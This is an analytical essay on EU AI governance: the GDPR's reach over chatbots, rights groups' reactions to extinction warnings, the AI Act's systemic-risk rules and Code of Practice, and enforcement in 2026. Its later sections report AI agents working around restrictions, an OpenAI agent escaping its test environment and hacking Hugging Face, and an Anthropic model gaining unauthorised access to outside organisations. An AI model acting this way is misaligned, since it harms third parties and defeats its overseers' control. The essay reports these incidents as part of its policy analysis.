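These cases suggest that early orders and negotiations changed chatbots more than fines did. But when a company settles, nobody rules on whether its conduct was legal, so other developers learn little from the case. The Cross-Border Data Forum notes that regulators have produced many guidelines on training models but very few formal decisions. The guidelines would carry more weight if an authority had defended them successfully in court.

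### What data protection law can reach in a chatbot

Data protection law applies when personal data appear in a model's training data, conversations or answers. Regulators can act before anyone has proved harm, as Italy's Garante did in March 2023. Few other European officials could have restricted ChatGPT so quickly. The law also protects people who never use a chatbot. The Garante noted that OpenAI's training data might include information on practically the whole Italian population, while ChatGPT had 1.8 million monthly users.

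But data protection law is not a measure of how dangerous a model is. A developer could train a model only on scientific papers, with permission and with the authors' names removed, and the model could still guide an amateur through making a dangerous virus. A data protection authority would find little to object to, yet it should immediately stop a developer from training a harmless poetry generator on stolen medical records. The GDPR does require companies to assess serious risks to people's "rights and freedoms", which include the right to life, but only risks that arise from processing personal data, and the first model's danger comes from its knowledge of viruses.

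Data protection law partly covers cyberattacks. OpenAI has to protect its own users' data, and a hacker who uses a chatbot to steal a hospital's records breaks the law. Neither rule requires the developer to test whether its model is good at hacking. A model that evaded its developer's control would raise a data protection issue only if it also obtained personal data.

Restricting a service also does not remove the model behind it. DeepSeek publishes the files of its main models, so an Italian company can download one and run it on its own computers. That company would then be responsible for the personal data it processed. Under Opinion 28/2024, it should also ask how DeepSeek obtained the training data, although someone who downloaded the same files to plan an attack would ignore that guidance.

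Other EU laws now cover some of what the GDPR leaves out. In August 2026 the Commission placed ChatGPT under the stricter rules of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, because it had more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. Adnkronos' *ChatGPT, Reddit e Roblox nel mirino dell'antitrust UE* (2026) reports that OpenAI has until the end of December to comply. Under those rules, very large services must assess wider risks, including those to public security and minors, whether or not personal data are involved. The rules apply based on a service's size, so a dangerous model with few users would not be covered.

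## How rights groups received warnings of human extinction

On 30 May 2023, two months after Italy's data protection authority restricted ChatGPT, the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence warning that put "the risk of extinction from AI" in the same class as pandemics and nuclear war. The head of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, signed it. European rights groups were campaigning over the AI Act at the time, and most of those that responded thought the warning drew attention to the wrong problem.

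### The statement and the first replies

The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) names as signatories Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, and Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had both won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. The Next Web's *AI poses ‘risk of extinction,’ warn European tech luminaries* (2023) also lists Microsoft's chief technology officer and the musician Grimes. The one-sentence statement did not explain how AI could cause extinction or what anyone should do about it, so people with very different views could sign it, but critics had to guess at the reasoning.

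Two Amnesty staff members, Eliza Campbell and Michael Kleinman, replied within weeks in Amnesty International's *Global* (2023), an opinion piece for Al Jazeera. They saw "a brutal double irony" in the warning, because the signatories included the people building the technology, who also had the power to make it safe. They wanted companies to carry out human rights due diligence, as set out in UN principles for business, which means looking for actual and potential harms in advance, disclosing them, and preventing or repairing them.

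Campbell and Kleinman did not deny that AI could be catastrophic. Their examples of harm were spyware, racist and sexist answers from ChatGPT, and Facebook's role in the ethnic cleansing of the Rohingya in Myanmar. But due diligence also covers potential harms, so a company that took it seriously would have to ask whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon.

The Institute for Human Rights and Business, a research organisation, was more receptive. Its *Existential risk or tool for inclusive prosperity?* (July 2023) compared uncontrolled advances in AI to the climate crisis, as a threat that called for unprecedented action and new forms of cooperation.

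EDRi, Access Now, AlgorithmWatch and Amnesty were concentrating on the AI Act that summer. Access Now's *A civil society statement on fundamental rights* set out their joint demands, which included clear obligations for providers of general-purpose AI. They argued that smaller companies and users should not have to carry duties better suited to the original developers. Their concern here was fairness rather than catastrophe, although the same obligations could also help prevent catastrophe.

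### Von der Leyen's speech

In her *2023 State of the Union Address* on 13 September, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, read the whole statement to the European Parliament. She introduced it by mentioning AI's "very real threats" and did not bring up extinction again. Most of her proposals would have made sense without the warning. She wanted Parliament and the Council to adopt the AI Act as soon as possible, scientists to form a global panel on AI like the one on climate change, and European start-ups to get access to the EU's supercomputers.

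CEPS, a Brussels think tank that is not a rights group, disliked even this brief allusion. CEPS (2024) linked it to fear of a machine takeover like the one in the *Terminator* films, and was thankful that extinction does not appear in the AI Act.

### The open letter to Britain's summit

The British government gave the subject much more attention. It invited governments and AI companies to a summit on "frontier" AI (the most advanced models) at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Two days before it opened, more than 100 organisations and experts sent Prime Minister Rishi Sunak an open letter coordinated by the Trades Union Congress (TUC), Connected by Data and the Open Rights Group. *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”* (Cantwell-Corn, 2023) lists Access Now, Amnesty International, Article 19, Privacy International and the European Trade Union Confederation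 among the signatories.

The letter made two complaints. One was that a "closed door event" gave companies a say in the rules for their own products and left out most workers and affected communities. This complaint holds no matter how dangerous AI is. If anything, a real risk of extinction would be a reason to include more people.

The organisations also objected to the agenda, calling the summit "overly focused on speculation about the remote 'existential risks'" of frontier systems. They wanted it to address the problems of people who lose their jobs because of an algorithm, get worse loan terms because of their postcode, or live under biometric surveillance. They argued that solving today's problems would also "lay the foundations for managing future risks".

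Experience inspecting welfare software would only partly prepare a regulator for more dangerous AI systems. The regulator would already have lawyers, investigators and a habit of demanding documents, all of which would help. But it would not have learned how to test whether a model can help an amateur produce a virus. That takes biologists and security clearances, which a regulator would not gain from ten years of work on credit scores.

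In Amnesty International's *Global UK artificial intelligence summit must not ignore severe rights harms* (2023), Damini Satija, who led its work on algorithms, warned against "speculative discourses" and "alarmist narratives". She pointed out that Sunak had praised AI for catching benefit cheats only a week earlier, and said the British welfare ministry had unfairly investigated disabled people in a previous trial. She also blamed the Dutch childcare scandal on a discriminatory AI system, although strict repayment rules caused more of the harm.

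ARTICLE 19's *UK AI safety must start with protecting human rights at home* was mostly about face recognition, which a British minister was urging the police to use much more often. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, asked for regulation of "the full range of risks", including those already affecting the public.

A week after the summit, AlgorithmWatch took a milder position than Amnesty. Oliver Marsh wrote in *Missed Opportunities to Address Real Risks* that considering novel risks is "not, in and of itself, a bad thing", and that governments should pay attention to national security risks even if they are speculative. He objected that wealthy organisations were already promoting the subject, so a government could do more good by giving attention to people without power. He also saw a use for the summit's agreement that companies would let governments help test models before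 release, which might make up for weak self-assessment under the AI Act.

Access Now responded most harshly, complaining in *Why human rights must be at the core of AI governance* (2024) of "fear-mongering over science fiction risks that will never materialize". It blamed the growing influence of groups close to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and called their approach "fundamentally misaligned with human rights". Its prediction that the risks will never materialize is much harder to defend than the request for different priorities that most of the other groups had made.

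American critics made similar arguments at the time. In Scientific American, Alex Hanna and Emily Bender contrasted routine discrimination in housing and health care with an "imagined potential to wipe out humanity". The main difference was that the European groups had a law under negotiation, so they could name the articles they wanted politicians to discuss instead.

### AlgorithmWatch's case against longtermism

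AlgorithmWatch set out its reasoning at length in September 2025 in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025). Loi, Müller and Spielkamp state on the first page that the organisation takes long-term risks seriously, but they object to making artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical system with general abilities like a human's, the only concern. They mainly criticise longtermism, which they define as the view that effects on the far future, such as the probability of extinction, should dominate today's decisions.

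The argument begins with technological determinism, the belief that technology advances along a fixed path whatever people decide. If AGI is coming anyway, the only question left is how to make it safe, and citizens never get to decide whether they want it. Loi and colleagues quote Altman's claim that OpenAI knows how to build AGI, and an estimate by the philosophers William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse that the effective "cognitive labor" of AI models is growing more than twentyfold a year.

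The criticism fits Altman, whose company benefits if everyone regards its product as inevitable, but it fits people who fear extinction much less well. The paper cites an article by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as an example of determinism with a pessimistic tone, yet he calls in its title to "Shut it All Down". Someone who believed the outcome was fixed would not call for that. MacAskill and Moorhouse make a conditional forecast that business can go on as usual only if current trends more or less stop. One can doubt the trends, but extrapolating them is a use of evidence, and governments do the same with pension costs and sea levels.

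The next premise is that numbers give a false impression of precision. Repeated trials can establish the probability that a coin lands heads, whereas estimates of the probability that AI will kill everyone come from asking experts about an event that has never happened. Loi and colleagues are right to separate the two, and a survey figure of 5% should not carry the same authority as an accident rate. But ignorance does not make the probability small, and someone who distrusts the figure of 5% has no better grounds for choosing 0.005%.

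They also suspect that longtermists prefer dangers with short causal chains because these are easier to model. As a counterexample, they describe a longer chain in which human rights violations erode democracy, weak democracies fail to cooperate, and countries that cannot cooperate cannot deal with threats to their existence. They consider this route to collapse about as plausible as AI escaping control, though they concede that the supposed bias needs empirical research.

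Some of the researchers they criticise would agree about the chain. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) had already argued that the social and political effects of existing AI could make other existential risks worse. It is still reasonable to discount long chains, because every added step makes the outcome less likely. If each of the three steps had an even chance of following from the one before, the probability of the whole sequence would be one in eight. That would still be alarming enough to give people who worry about extinction a reason to support rights groups.

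The third premise concerns neutrality. Loi and colleagues argue that a policy of preventing extinction is political, even though almost everyone agrees that extinction would be bad, because the method favours harms that can be counted and multiplied over those that cannot, such as humiliation or unfair treatment. An official who spends a budget on preventing extinction has made a political choice about whose problems come first, but so has an official who spends it on welfare algorithms. The point is therefore a reason to debate priorities openly, but it does not show which ones are right.

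Finally, the paper argues that benefits elsewhere cannot simply outweigh violations of basic rights. It acknowledges in a note that this holds at least if rights work as "side-constraints", the philosopher Robert Nozick's term for limits on what anyone may do in pursuit of a goal. For example, a hospital may not take a healthy visitor's organs to save five patients.

Side-constraints would rule out some ways of preventing a catastrophe, such as jailing AI researchers without trial, but not prevention itself. Requiring a company to test a model for weapons knowledge before release violates nobody's basic rights, and it protects the right to life of everyone a resulting weapon might have killed. A court applying the proportionality test would also consider the size of the danger when weighing an interference with privacy.

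### The 1% example

Loi and colleagues illustrate the problem with a short calculation. If an event has a 1% chance of happening and would affect "virtually infinite future generations", multiplying the two gives a result larger than for anything that affects only people alive now. Preventing extinction then comes before every other need, including respect for the rights of people living today.

The calculation uses expected value, which is the size of an outcome multiplied by its probability. Suppose a government can spend money either on hospitals that will certainly save 100,000 lives or on AI safety measures that reduce the risk of extinction. Suppose also that, if humanity survives, ten quadrillion people (a one followed by sixteen zeros) will live in the future, compared with the eight billion alive today.

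| Whose lives count | Measures cut the risk by one percentage point | Measures cut the risk by one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| Future people | 100 trillion expected lives | 10 billion expected lives |
| People alive today | 80 million expected lives | 8,000 expected lives |

AlgorithmWatch's worry is clear from the first row, where reducing the risk of extinction by even one in a million, which nobody could measure, is worth 100,000 times as much as the hospitals. Almost any project could claim an effect that small, so a government that reasoned this way would have no basis for refusing anyone with a frightening story. If the number of future people were infinite, the method would fail altogether, because every cut in the risk would have the same infinite value and nobody could say which safety measure was better.

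The second row leaves out future generations. Without them, the hospitals save more lives than the tiny cut in extinction risk, as common sense suggests, but a cut of a full percentage point still saves 800 times as many lives as the hospitals. A person can therefore reject longtermism entirely and still regard a 1% risk of extinction as one of the most important problems in the world.

One per cent is also not a tiny probability. No authority would license an airliner with a 1% chance of crashing on each flight. *Big bang, low bar*, an article about risk assessment in public debate, disagrees with commentators who dismiss existential risk from AI as hypothetical, including the editors of *Nature*. Regulators of nuclear plants and dams spend most of their time on accidents that have not happened and probably never will.

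The same reasoning covers disasters far short of extinction. If an AI-assisted attack might kill 100,000 people, a government can prepare for it as it prepares for floods, without a theory about the value of the distant future. AlgorithmWatch seems to accept this, since a note by Loi and colleagues says that AI companies "appropriately prioritize" testing for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers, and calls these safety measures justified. Their criticism is therefore strong against moral calculations about the distant future, but it is weak against the more ordinary case for preventing mass harm.

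### Is extinction talk an industry strategy?

In April 2026 AlgorithmWatch published a more hostile article, *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026). Kayser-Bril compares AI companies with the American cigarette makers who met at a New York hotel in December 1953 and responded to evidence of harm by calling for more research. Kayser-Bril argues that AI executives have found a better method, which is to exaggerate future dangers so that present ones look small and only the companies seem able to control what they have built.

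In March 2023 Elon Musk and others called for a moratorium on new language models. Kayser-Bril's best evidence is that, by his account, none of the executives who signed the call observed one. He recalls that Musk had promoted the hyperloop, a transport system that existed only in theory, to derail plans for a high-speed railway in California. He also notes that a 2021 Commission document did not list societal collapse among the risks of AI, but von der Leyen was quoting the extinction statement two years later.

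Kayser-Bril writes that von der Leyen praised American companies' voluntary rules a few seconds after mentioning extinction in her speech, and that she pushed to water down the AI Act a few months later. This account is misleading. Von der Leyen thanked Parliament for its work on the Act and urged its quick adoption before she turned to the American rules. Right after that, she asked companies in Europe to follow the Act's principles voluntarily until it became binding. If Kayser-Bril means the amendments that the Commission proposed in November 2025, those came more than two years after the speech.

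He also describes the extinction statement as an open letter published by the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic. They signed it, but a non-profit organisation published it, and the statement's best-known signatories were scientists. Hinton had left Google that month to speak freely about the dangers. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the letter calling for a moratorium, had signed the rights groups' own statement on the AI Act in 2021. Their involvement is hard to explain as part of a plan to protect company profits.

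Some executives may well have found the warnings convenient. Kayser-Bril thinks a secret agreement unlikely and suggests that they simply noticed how well the story worked. But a company can profit from a true warning, as makers of smoke alarms do. The tobacco comparison also fails in an important way, because cigarette makers denied a danger that independent scientists had found, while the AI companies were repeating one that some independent scientists took seriously. And if the aim was to escape regulation in Europe, it failed, since the final AI Act gave the makers of the most powerful models duties that the Commission's 2021 draft had not contained.

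### Do the warnings distract people from present harms?

The open letter, Access Now and Kayser-Bril all assume that discussing extinction draws attention away from present harms. Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether this happens among ordinary readers in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants: 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third.

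The researchers randomly divided participants into four groups. One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as an existential threat to humanity. Another read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the groups would react to the content rather than the writing. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, or how large their impact would be.

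The table shows how the extinction headlines changed ratings compared with the control group. "Clear" means the result remained statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of hypotheses they tested.

| Rating | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28, clear | Not reported | +0.25, clear |
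| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18, clear | Not reported | +0.12, not clear |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | Not reported | +0.36, not clear | +0.07, not clear |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | Not reported | −0.42, borderline | +0.11, not clear |

If extinction stories crowded out other worries, the last three rows should contain negative numbers, but only one does. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The researchers had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with that many tests, three or four would be expected to look significant at the 5% level even if no effect existed. After correcting for this, the probability of seeing such a result by chance was 5.1%, just above the usual limit of 5%. When the researchers asked the question again in the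 third experiment, they found no drop.

In all groups of the third experiment, participants considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones. This agrees with work by people who want the public to demand stricter rules. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and concluded that extinction stories do not produce lasting mobilisation, while concern rises when the subject is jobs, relationships or mental health. Extinction stories are therefore unlikely to displace people's other worries.

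The experiments were limited because participants saw five headlines once, rather than months of news coverage, and none of the samples came from an EU country. More importantly, survey respondents can give both kinds of harm the highest rating, but lawmakers have to divide limited time between them. At a two-day summit, each session on runaway AI leaves less time for welfare software. A ministry that hires ten experts on biological weapons may have no posts left for experts on discrimination. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) also notes that Hoes and Gilardi's result is evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

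The rights groups' complaint was mainly about governments, so the experiments do not refute it. The complaint was plainly justified for the Bletchley Park summit, because the British government chose the topic and left the others out. It is weaker for the AI Act. Parliament voted for a complete ban on live face recognition two weeks after the extinction statement. The ban failed because national governments wanted exceptions for police, which they had demanded before anyone in Brussels was talking about extinction. However, negotiators also had to find time that autumn for new rules on general-purpose models, which may have left less time for rights issues.

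### The charge of speculation after 2026

When the groups called frontier risks speculative in 2023, they had a good case. Models then made frequent mistakes and could do little without constant human direction. By late 2026, researchers had observed part of the danger. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body set up around the time of the 2023 summit, found that the strongest models could break into a simulated, hardened company network without human help. The conditions favoured the attacker, since the testers had switched off the models' safeguards and nobody was defending the network. But a skilled criminal might also remove safeguards, and many real networks have weak defences.

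Evidence also came from AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own. Anthropic reported that its agents had taken unintended actions on real websites during tests and internal use, mostly by working around a restriction instead of stopping. The company judged the effects minimal. The incidents show that an agent can ignore a limit that gets in the way of its task, though they involved no plan to seize power.

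The evidence undermines the habit of treating everything beyond today's documented harms as science fiction. A cyberattack that shut down a region's hospitals would be a catastrophe well short of extinction, and any human rights organisation would recognise its victims' rights to life and health care. The evidence does not show that AI will cause human extinction. That would require far more capable systems and a failure by people to contain them, and both remain forecasts. Access Now's prediction that the risks "will never materialize" looks reckless if it covers large cyberattacks, though nobody can yet say whether it is wrong about extinction.

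AlgorithmWatch's 2025 paper holds up better because it exempted tests for weapons of mass destruction from its criticism and said that highly capable models "already demand urgent governance". The organisation's tone has varied. Marsh accepted in 2023 that governments should consider novel risks, and the 2025 paper went further by promising "robust guardrails for the uncertain future". Kayser-Bril's later article again treated the subject mainly as a trick. That article appeared under his own name in a newsletter, so the 2025 position paper is the better guide to what AlgorithmWatch would support. Nothing in it would prevent the organisation from backing strict rules for the most capable models.

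## Fundamental rights in the rules for the most capable AI models

The AI Act contains strict rules for the most capable models. Rights groups did not oppose these rules, but feared that they would cover weapons and runaway AI and leave out discrimination and privacy. The argument peaked in spring 2025, while experts were drafting the Code of Practice, a voluntary document that developers can follow to show that they comply with the Act.

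### How general-purpose models entered the Act

The Commission's April 2021 draft sorted AI systems by their intended purpose, such as scoring loan applicants. General-purpose AI models can do many tasks in many different products, so the draft hardly covered them. National governments in the Council began working on this gap later that year. Their common position of December 2022 would have applied some of the requirements for high-risk systems to general-purpose systems and let the Commission settle the details.

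OpenAI had released ChatGPT six days earlier, and the subject soon became much more prominent. Parliament's position of June 2023 would have required developers of such models to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law. This was close to rights groups' demand for clear duties on the original developers.

In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules and proposed codes of conduct. The deal of December 2023 kept the rules binding. On top of the basic duties on documentation and copyright, Article 55 requires developers of models with "systemic risk" to test them, assess and reduce those risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Whether a developer has to look for discrimination therefore depends largely on what counts as a systemic risk.

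### The definition, clause by clause

In *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues built the safety and security chapter around the definition of systemic risk in Article 3(65) of the Act.

The risk must first be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. Article 3(64) defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. On a strict reading, a risk does not count if weaker models pose it to the same degree. Expert help with making a virus would probably qualify, but writing insults would not.

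The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach (how widely people and companies use them) or because of the harm they do, or can foreseeably do, to fundamental rights, health, safety, public security or society in general. Rights have the same rank here as safety and security. Reach can explain why the impact is large, but the grammar of the sentence suggests that the risk must still be specific to advanced capabilities.

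Finally, the risk must be one that "can be propagated at scale across the value chain", which runs from the developer through the companies that build products on the model to their customers. If hundreds of hiring tools used the same model, a flaw in it would meet this condition.

Recital 110, part of the Act's preamble, gives examples of systemic risks, including major accidents, disruption of critical sectors and lower barriers to making weapons, as well as harmful bias and discrimination, disinformation and harm to privacy. It adds that systemic risks grow with both a model's capabilities and its reach. Recitals help judges interpret a law but cannot override its articles, so the list supports a broad reading but does not settle the matter.

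A separate article determines which models fall under the strict rules. Under that article, a model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each word fragment in the training text. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 17 trillion fragments would therefore need 6 × 10^11 × 1.7 × 10^13, or about 1.02 × 10^25 operations, just above the threshold.

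This threshold measures the size of the training run, not how many people use the model. But the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, and one of the criteria is reach, which the Act presumes to be high once 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access. A model can therefore come under the strict rules partly because many companies use it, even though those rules require its developer to look for risks specific to advanced capabilities.

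### Four versions of the Code

The Commission's AI Office appointed independent experts to write the Code. Yoshua Bengio, who had signed the extinction statement, chaired one of the working groups. The experts published three drafts before the final version, and each time they moved risks to fundamental rights to a different place in the text.

| Version | Where fundamental rights stood | What developers had to do about them |
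|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | Large-scale discrimination was on the main list of systemic risks | Assess it |
| Second draft, December 2024 | Among the "additional" risks | Consider them alongside the main list |
| Third draft, March 2025 | On an optional list | Decide for themselves whether to assess them |
| Final text, July 2025 | One of five broad types of risk, but not one of the four specified risks | Consider them every time, and assess those that meet the definition |

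The final Code specifies four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers. Every developer that signs the Code must assess all four. Fundamental rights appear in the description of harmful manipulation, which could exploit protected characteristics such as religion or ethnic origin.

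The wider list, in Appendix 1.1, names risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole, followed by examples that developers "will draw upon". The examples include risks to non-discrimination, privacy and free expression, as well as child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images. The final text is better for rights than the third draft because developers can no longer skip the subject, although they may still conclude that a particular risk to rights is not systemic.

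### Advanced capabilities or wide reach?

The drafters of the third version made rights optional partly because they read the definition as covering only risks that arise from high-impact capabilities. They also thought that other risks were "better addressed through other parts of the AI Act or other laws", as quoted in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) by the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital-rights organisation with a Brussels office, CDT Europe.

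The second reason is partly convincing. The same model can be harmless in a spelling checker and discriminatory in a hiring tool, and the company that builds the hiring tool knows which product it is making. CDT's *Civil society’s urgent warning*, an open letter from spring 2025, also mentions the more practical motive of making compliance easy by relying on safety frameworks that many companies already had. The signatories replied that all but one of the frameworks the drafters had cited did not meaningfully address human rights and child abuse material. Meta's and Google's frameworks left out bias and discrimination.

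CDT's own paper examines the other laws. Most of the AI Act's protections for rights apply to finished systems, and a product that uses a powerful model may not be high-risk at all. If it is high-risk, its maker must reduce only the risks that can be addressed through the product's design or by giving users information. The maker may be unable to fix a bias inside someone else's model, and the draft Code did not oblige the model's developer to tell the maker how it had checked its data for bias. Regulators were still working out how the GDPR applies to models. The Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for the largest platforms, does not require any assessment of rights.

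The Digital Services Act requires an assessment of risks to fundamental rights, but only from very large online platforms and search engines. ChatGPT now falls under those rules, but a hiring tool that runs on an OpenAI model does not.

CDT is persuasive about the gaps in other laws, but they do not prove that the AI Act's definition of systemic risk fills them. To show that it does, CDT relies on the Act's text and purpose. Under the Act, systemic risks increase with a model's reach, and developers must report serious incidents, including breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights. The Commission can also write its own rules if technical standards neglect fundamental rights, and CDT found it perplexing that the Code should be allowed to neglect them.

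Eight of the politicians who had negotiated the Act agreed, including Brando Benifei, one of Parliament's two lead negotiators, and Carme Artigas, who had led the talks for the Council. In March 2025 they wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, that they had never meant to make these assessments voluntary. They argued that the drafters had confused which models the strict rules cover with which risks developers must assess. In their view, capabilities or reach determine whether a model is covered, but the developer of a covered model must assess all its systemic risks, including those to rights. They also argued that only legislators may decide the essential points of a law, and asked Virkkunen to reject the Code if it did not improve.

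Their account of the negotiations deserves attention, but judges would give more weight to the text that Parliament and the Council adopted. That text uses a link to high-impact capabilities to define the risk itself as well as to classify models. If every risk from a powerful model counted, the phrase "specific to" would have no effect.

The drafters' strict reading also has a problem, because it could rule out risks on their own list. Weaker models could already write simple malicious code and misleading political messages, yet nobody proposed dropping cyberattacks or manipulation from the list. It makes more sense to call a risk specific to advanced capabilities if those capabilities make it much worse or give it a new form. Discrimination could then qualify in some cases, depending on the evidence.

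CDT offered some evidence of this kind, citing research that compared how language models judge people who write in African American English and in standard American English. The models associated African American English with less prestigious jobs, for example. According to CDT, the research found that making models larger could increase their prejudice against the dialect, even though larger models understood it better.

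This is good evidence against the assumption that discrimination is a fault of primitive software. It is weaker evidence of a systemic risk, because smaller models were also prejudiced and the research concerned an American dialect. Under the final Code, being specific to high-impact capabilities is an essential characteristic of a systemic risk. A risk that "increases with model capabilities" has only a contributing characteristic, and one that grows with reach has another. The drafters thus kept their reading of the definition in July 2025, but accepted that developers must at least examine risks to rights.

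### Who signed the 2025 letter

The open letter to Virkkunen followed the lawmakers' letter, which was published on 25 March 2025. Its signatories included ARTICLE 19, the Ada Lovelace Institute, CDT Europe and the children's rights organisation 5Rights. The Future Society and Pour Demain also signed, although both work largely on the safety of advanced AI.

The letter asked the drafters to add fundamental rights, child abuse material and non-consensual intimate images to the list of risks, and did not ask them to remove any of the risks that concern safety groups most. Both sides could support this because a longer list would not formally weaken the duty to test for weapons or loss of control. The added risks could still compete with those for the attention of a small regulator.

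### A biased model under the final Code

Suppose a developer's model runs inside hiring tools that 20,000 European employers use. Each year the model assesses three million applications from people with foreign-sounding names. It recommends 36% of them for an interview, compared with 40% of equally qualified applicants with local names. As a result, 120,000 people miss out on an interview every year. But the average employer sees only 150 of these applications and interviews six fewer people than it should, which could easily look like chance. The developer can detect the pattern far more easily than any employer can.

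Before releasing the model, the developer has to list the risks that might be systemic. The risk to non-discrimination belongs on the list because it is among the examples in Appendix 1.1. The developer then examines where the risk comes from. The Code lists "discriminatory bias" and the number of business users as possible sources, and both apply to this model.

Next, the developer decides whether the risk has the three essential characteristics. It clearly has two of them, because the effect on the EU's job market is large and the bias spreads through hundreds of products. The third, being specific to high-impact capabilities, is harder to judge. The developer could drop the risk by arguing that older software also sorted CVs unfairly. A critic could answer that employers trust this model with so many decisions only because it reads applications so well. The Code does not settle the question.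 The developer could not drop the risk of the model helping someone make a virus, because biological attacks are one of the specified risks.

A developer that dropped the risk would still have to describe in a report to the AI Office how it identified risks, and the Office could challenge its reasoning. The public might never find out, because developers must publish a summary only if that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

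If the developer keeps the risk on its list, it has to test the model and estimate how likely and how severe the harm is. To test for discrimination, it could send the model thousands of CVs that differ only in the name. The Code also suggests interviews and surveys with vulnerable groups. The developer then sets its own limit on the risk and justifies it. For the four specified risks, it must define measurable levels based largely on the model's capabilities. For discrimination, it may use another criterion if such levels are unsuitable, for example a maximum gap of one percentage point between equally qualified groups. It must also leave a safety margin, because tests can miss problems.

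A gap of four points would exceed that limit. The developer could then retrain the model, ban its use for hiring or keep it off the market, but it could not simply go ahead. This is stricter than the fundamental rights impact assessment that some users of high-risk AI must carry out, which does not stop them from proceeding after a bad result. But the developer chose the limit. If it had chosen five points, the model would have passed unless the AI Office objected.

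After release, a developer must also send a first report within 15 days if it learns, or has good reason to suspect, that its model led to a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights. The deadline is five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The reporting duty applies even if the developer had decided that discrimination was not a systemic risk, and the incident should make it reconsider that decision. But someone must first notice the breach, which may be hard in this example because each employer sees only six missing interviews.

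### Enforcement since August 2026

Developers have had duties under these rules since August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict access to the market and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the unit that evaluates models started with 36 staff.

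The Commission described systemic risk more broadly than the Code, which lists four risks. *EU unveils global AI watchdog team as landmark AI Act takes effect* (2026) quotes the Commission as also including "threats to fundamental rights". This suggests that officials expect developers to take fundamental rights seriously, although a press statement cannot change the legal definition.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how developers prevented people or AI from stealing their models (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). It also asked how much access they gave outside evaluators and how they monitored models after release. More than 30 companies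 received questions about copyright.

Two incidents from the summer then dominated the Commission's work. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) describes how an OpenAI agent escaped from its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. An Anthropic model also gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office considered the documents insufficient and sent formal requests.

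Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said on 11 September that it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". He added that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall a model (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). In November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that it asked how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. By early December the Commission was assessing the replies, and formal investigations could open that month, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

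The companies may have a defence, because the Act exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market. Lawyers told journalists that this exemption could cover the incidents, and Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) also questions whether the Act applies to models that escape from a test. The Code calls for developers to manage risks during development, but it is voluntary and cannot extend the Act. It would be strange if the exemption protected a company whose test had damaged someone else's computers. The hiring model would not raise this problem, since it causes harm only after employers start using it.

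None of the questions in these reports concerns discrimination, privacy or free expression. Of the reported questions, only those on copyright touch on a fundamental right, because Article 17 of the Charter protects intellectual property. Mätzler notes that developers of the most capable models received extra questions about their duties under Article 55. Some of these may also concern fundamental rights, since those duties can cover risks to rights.

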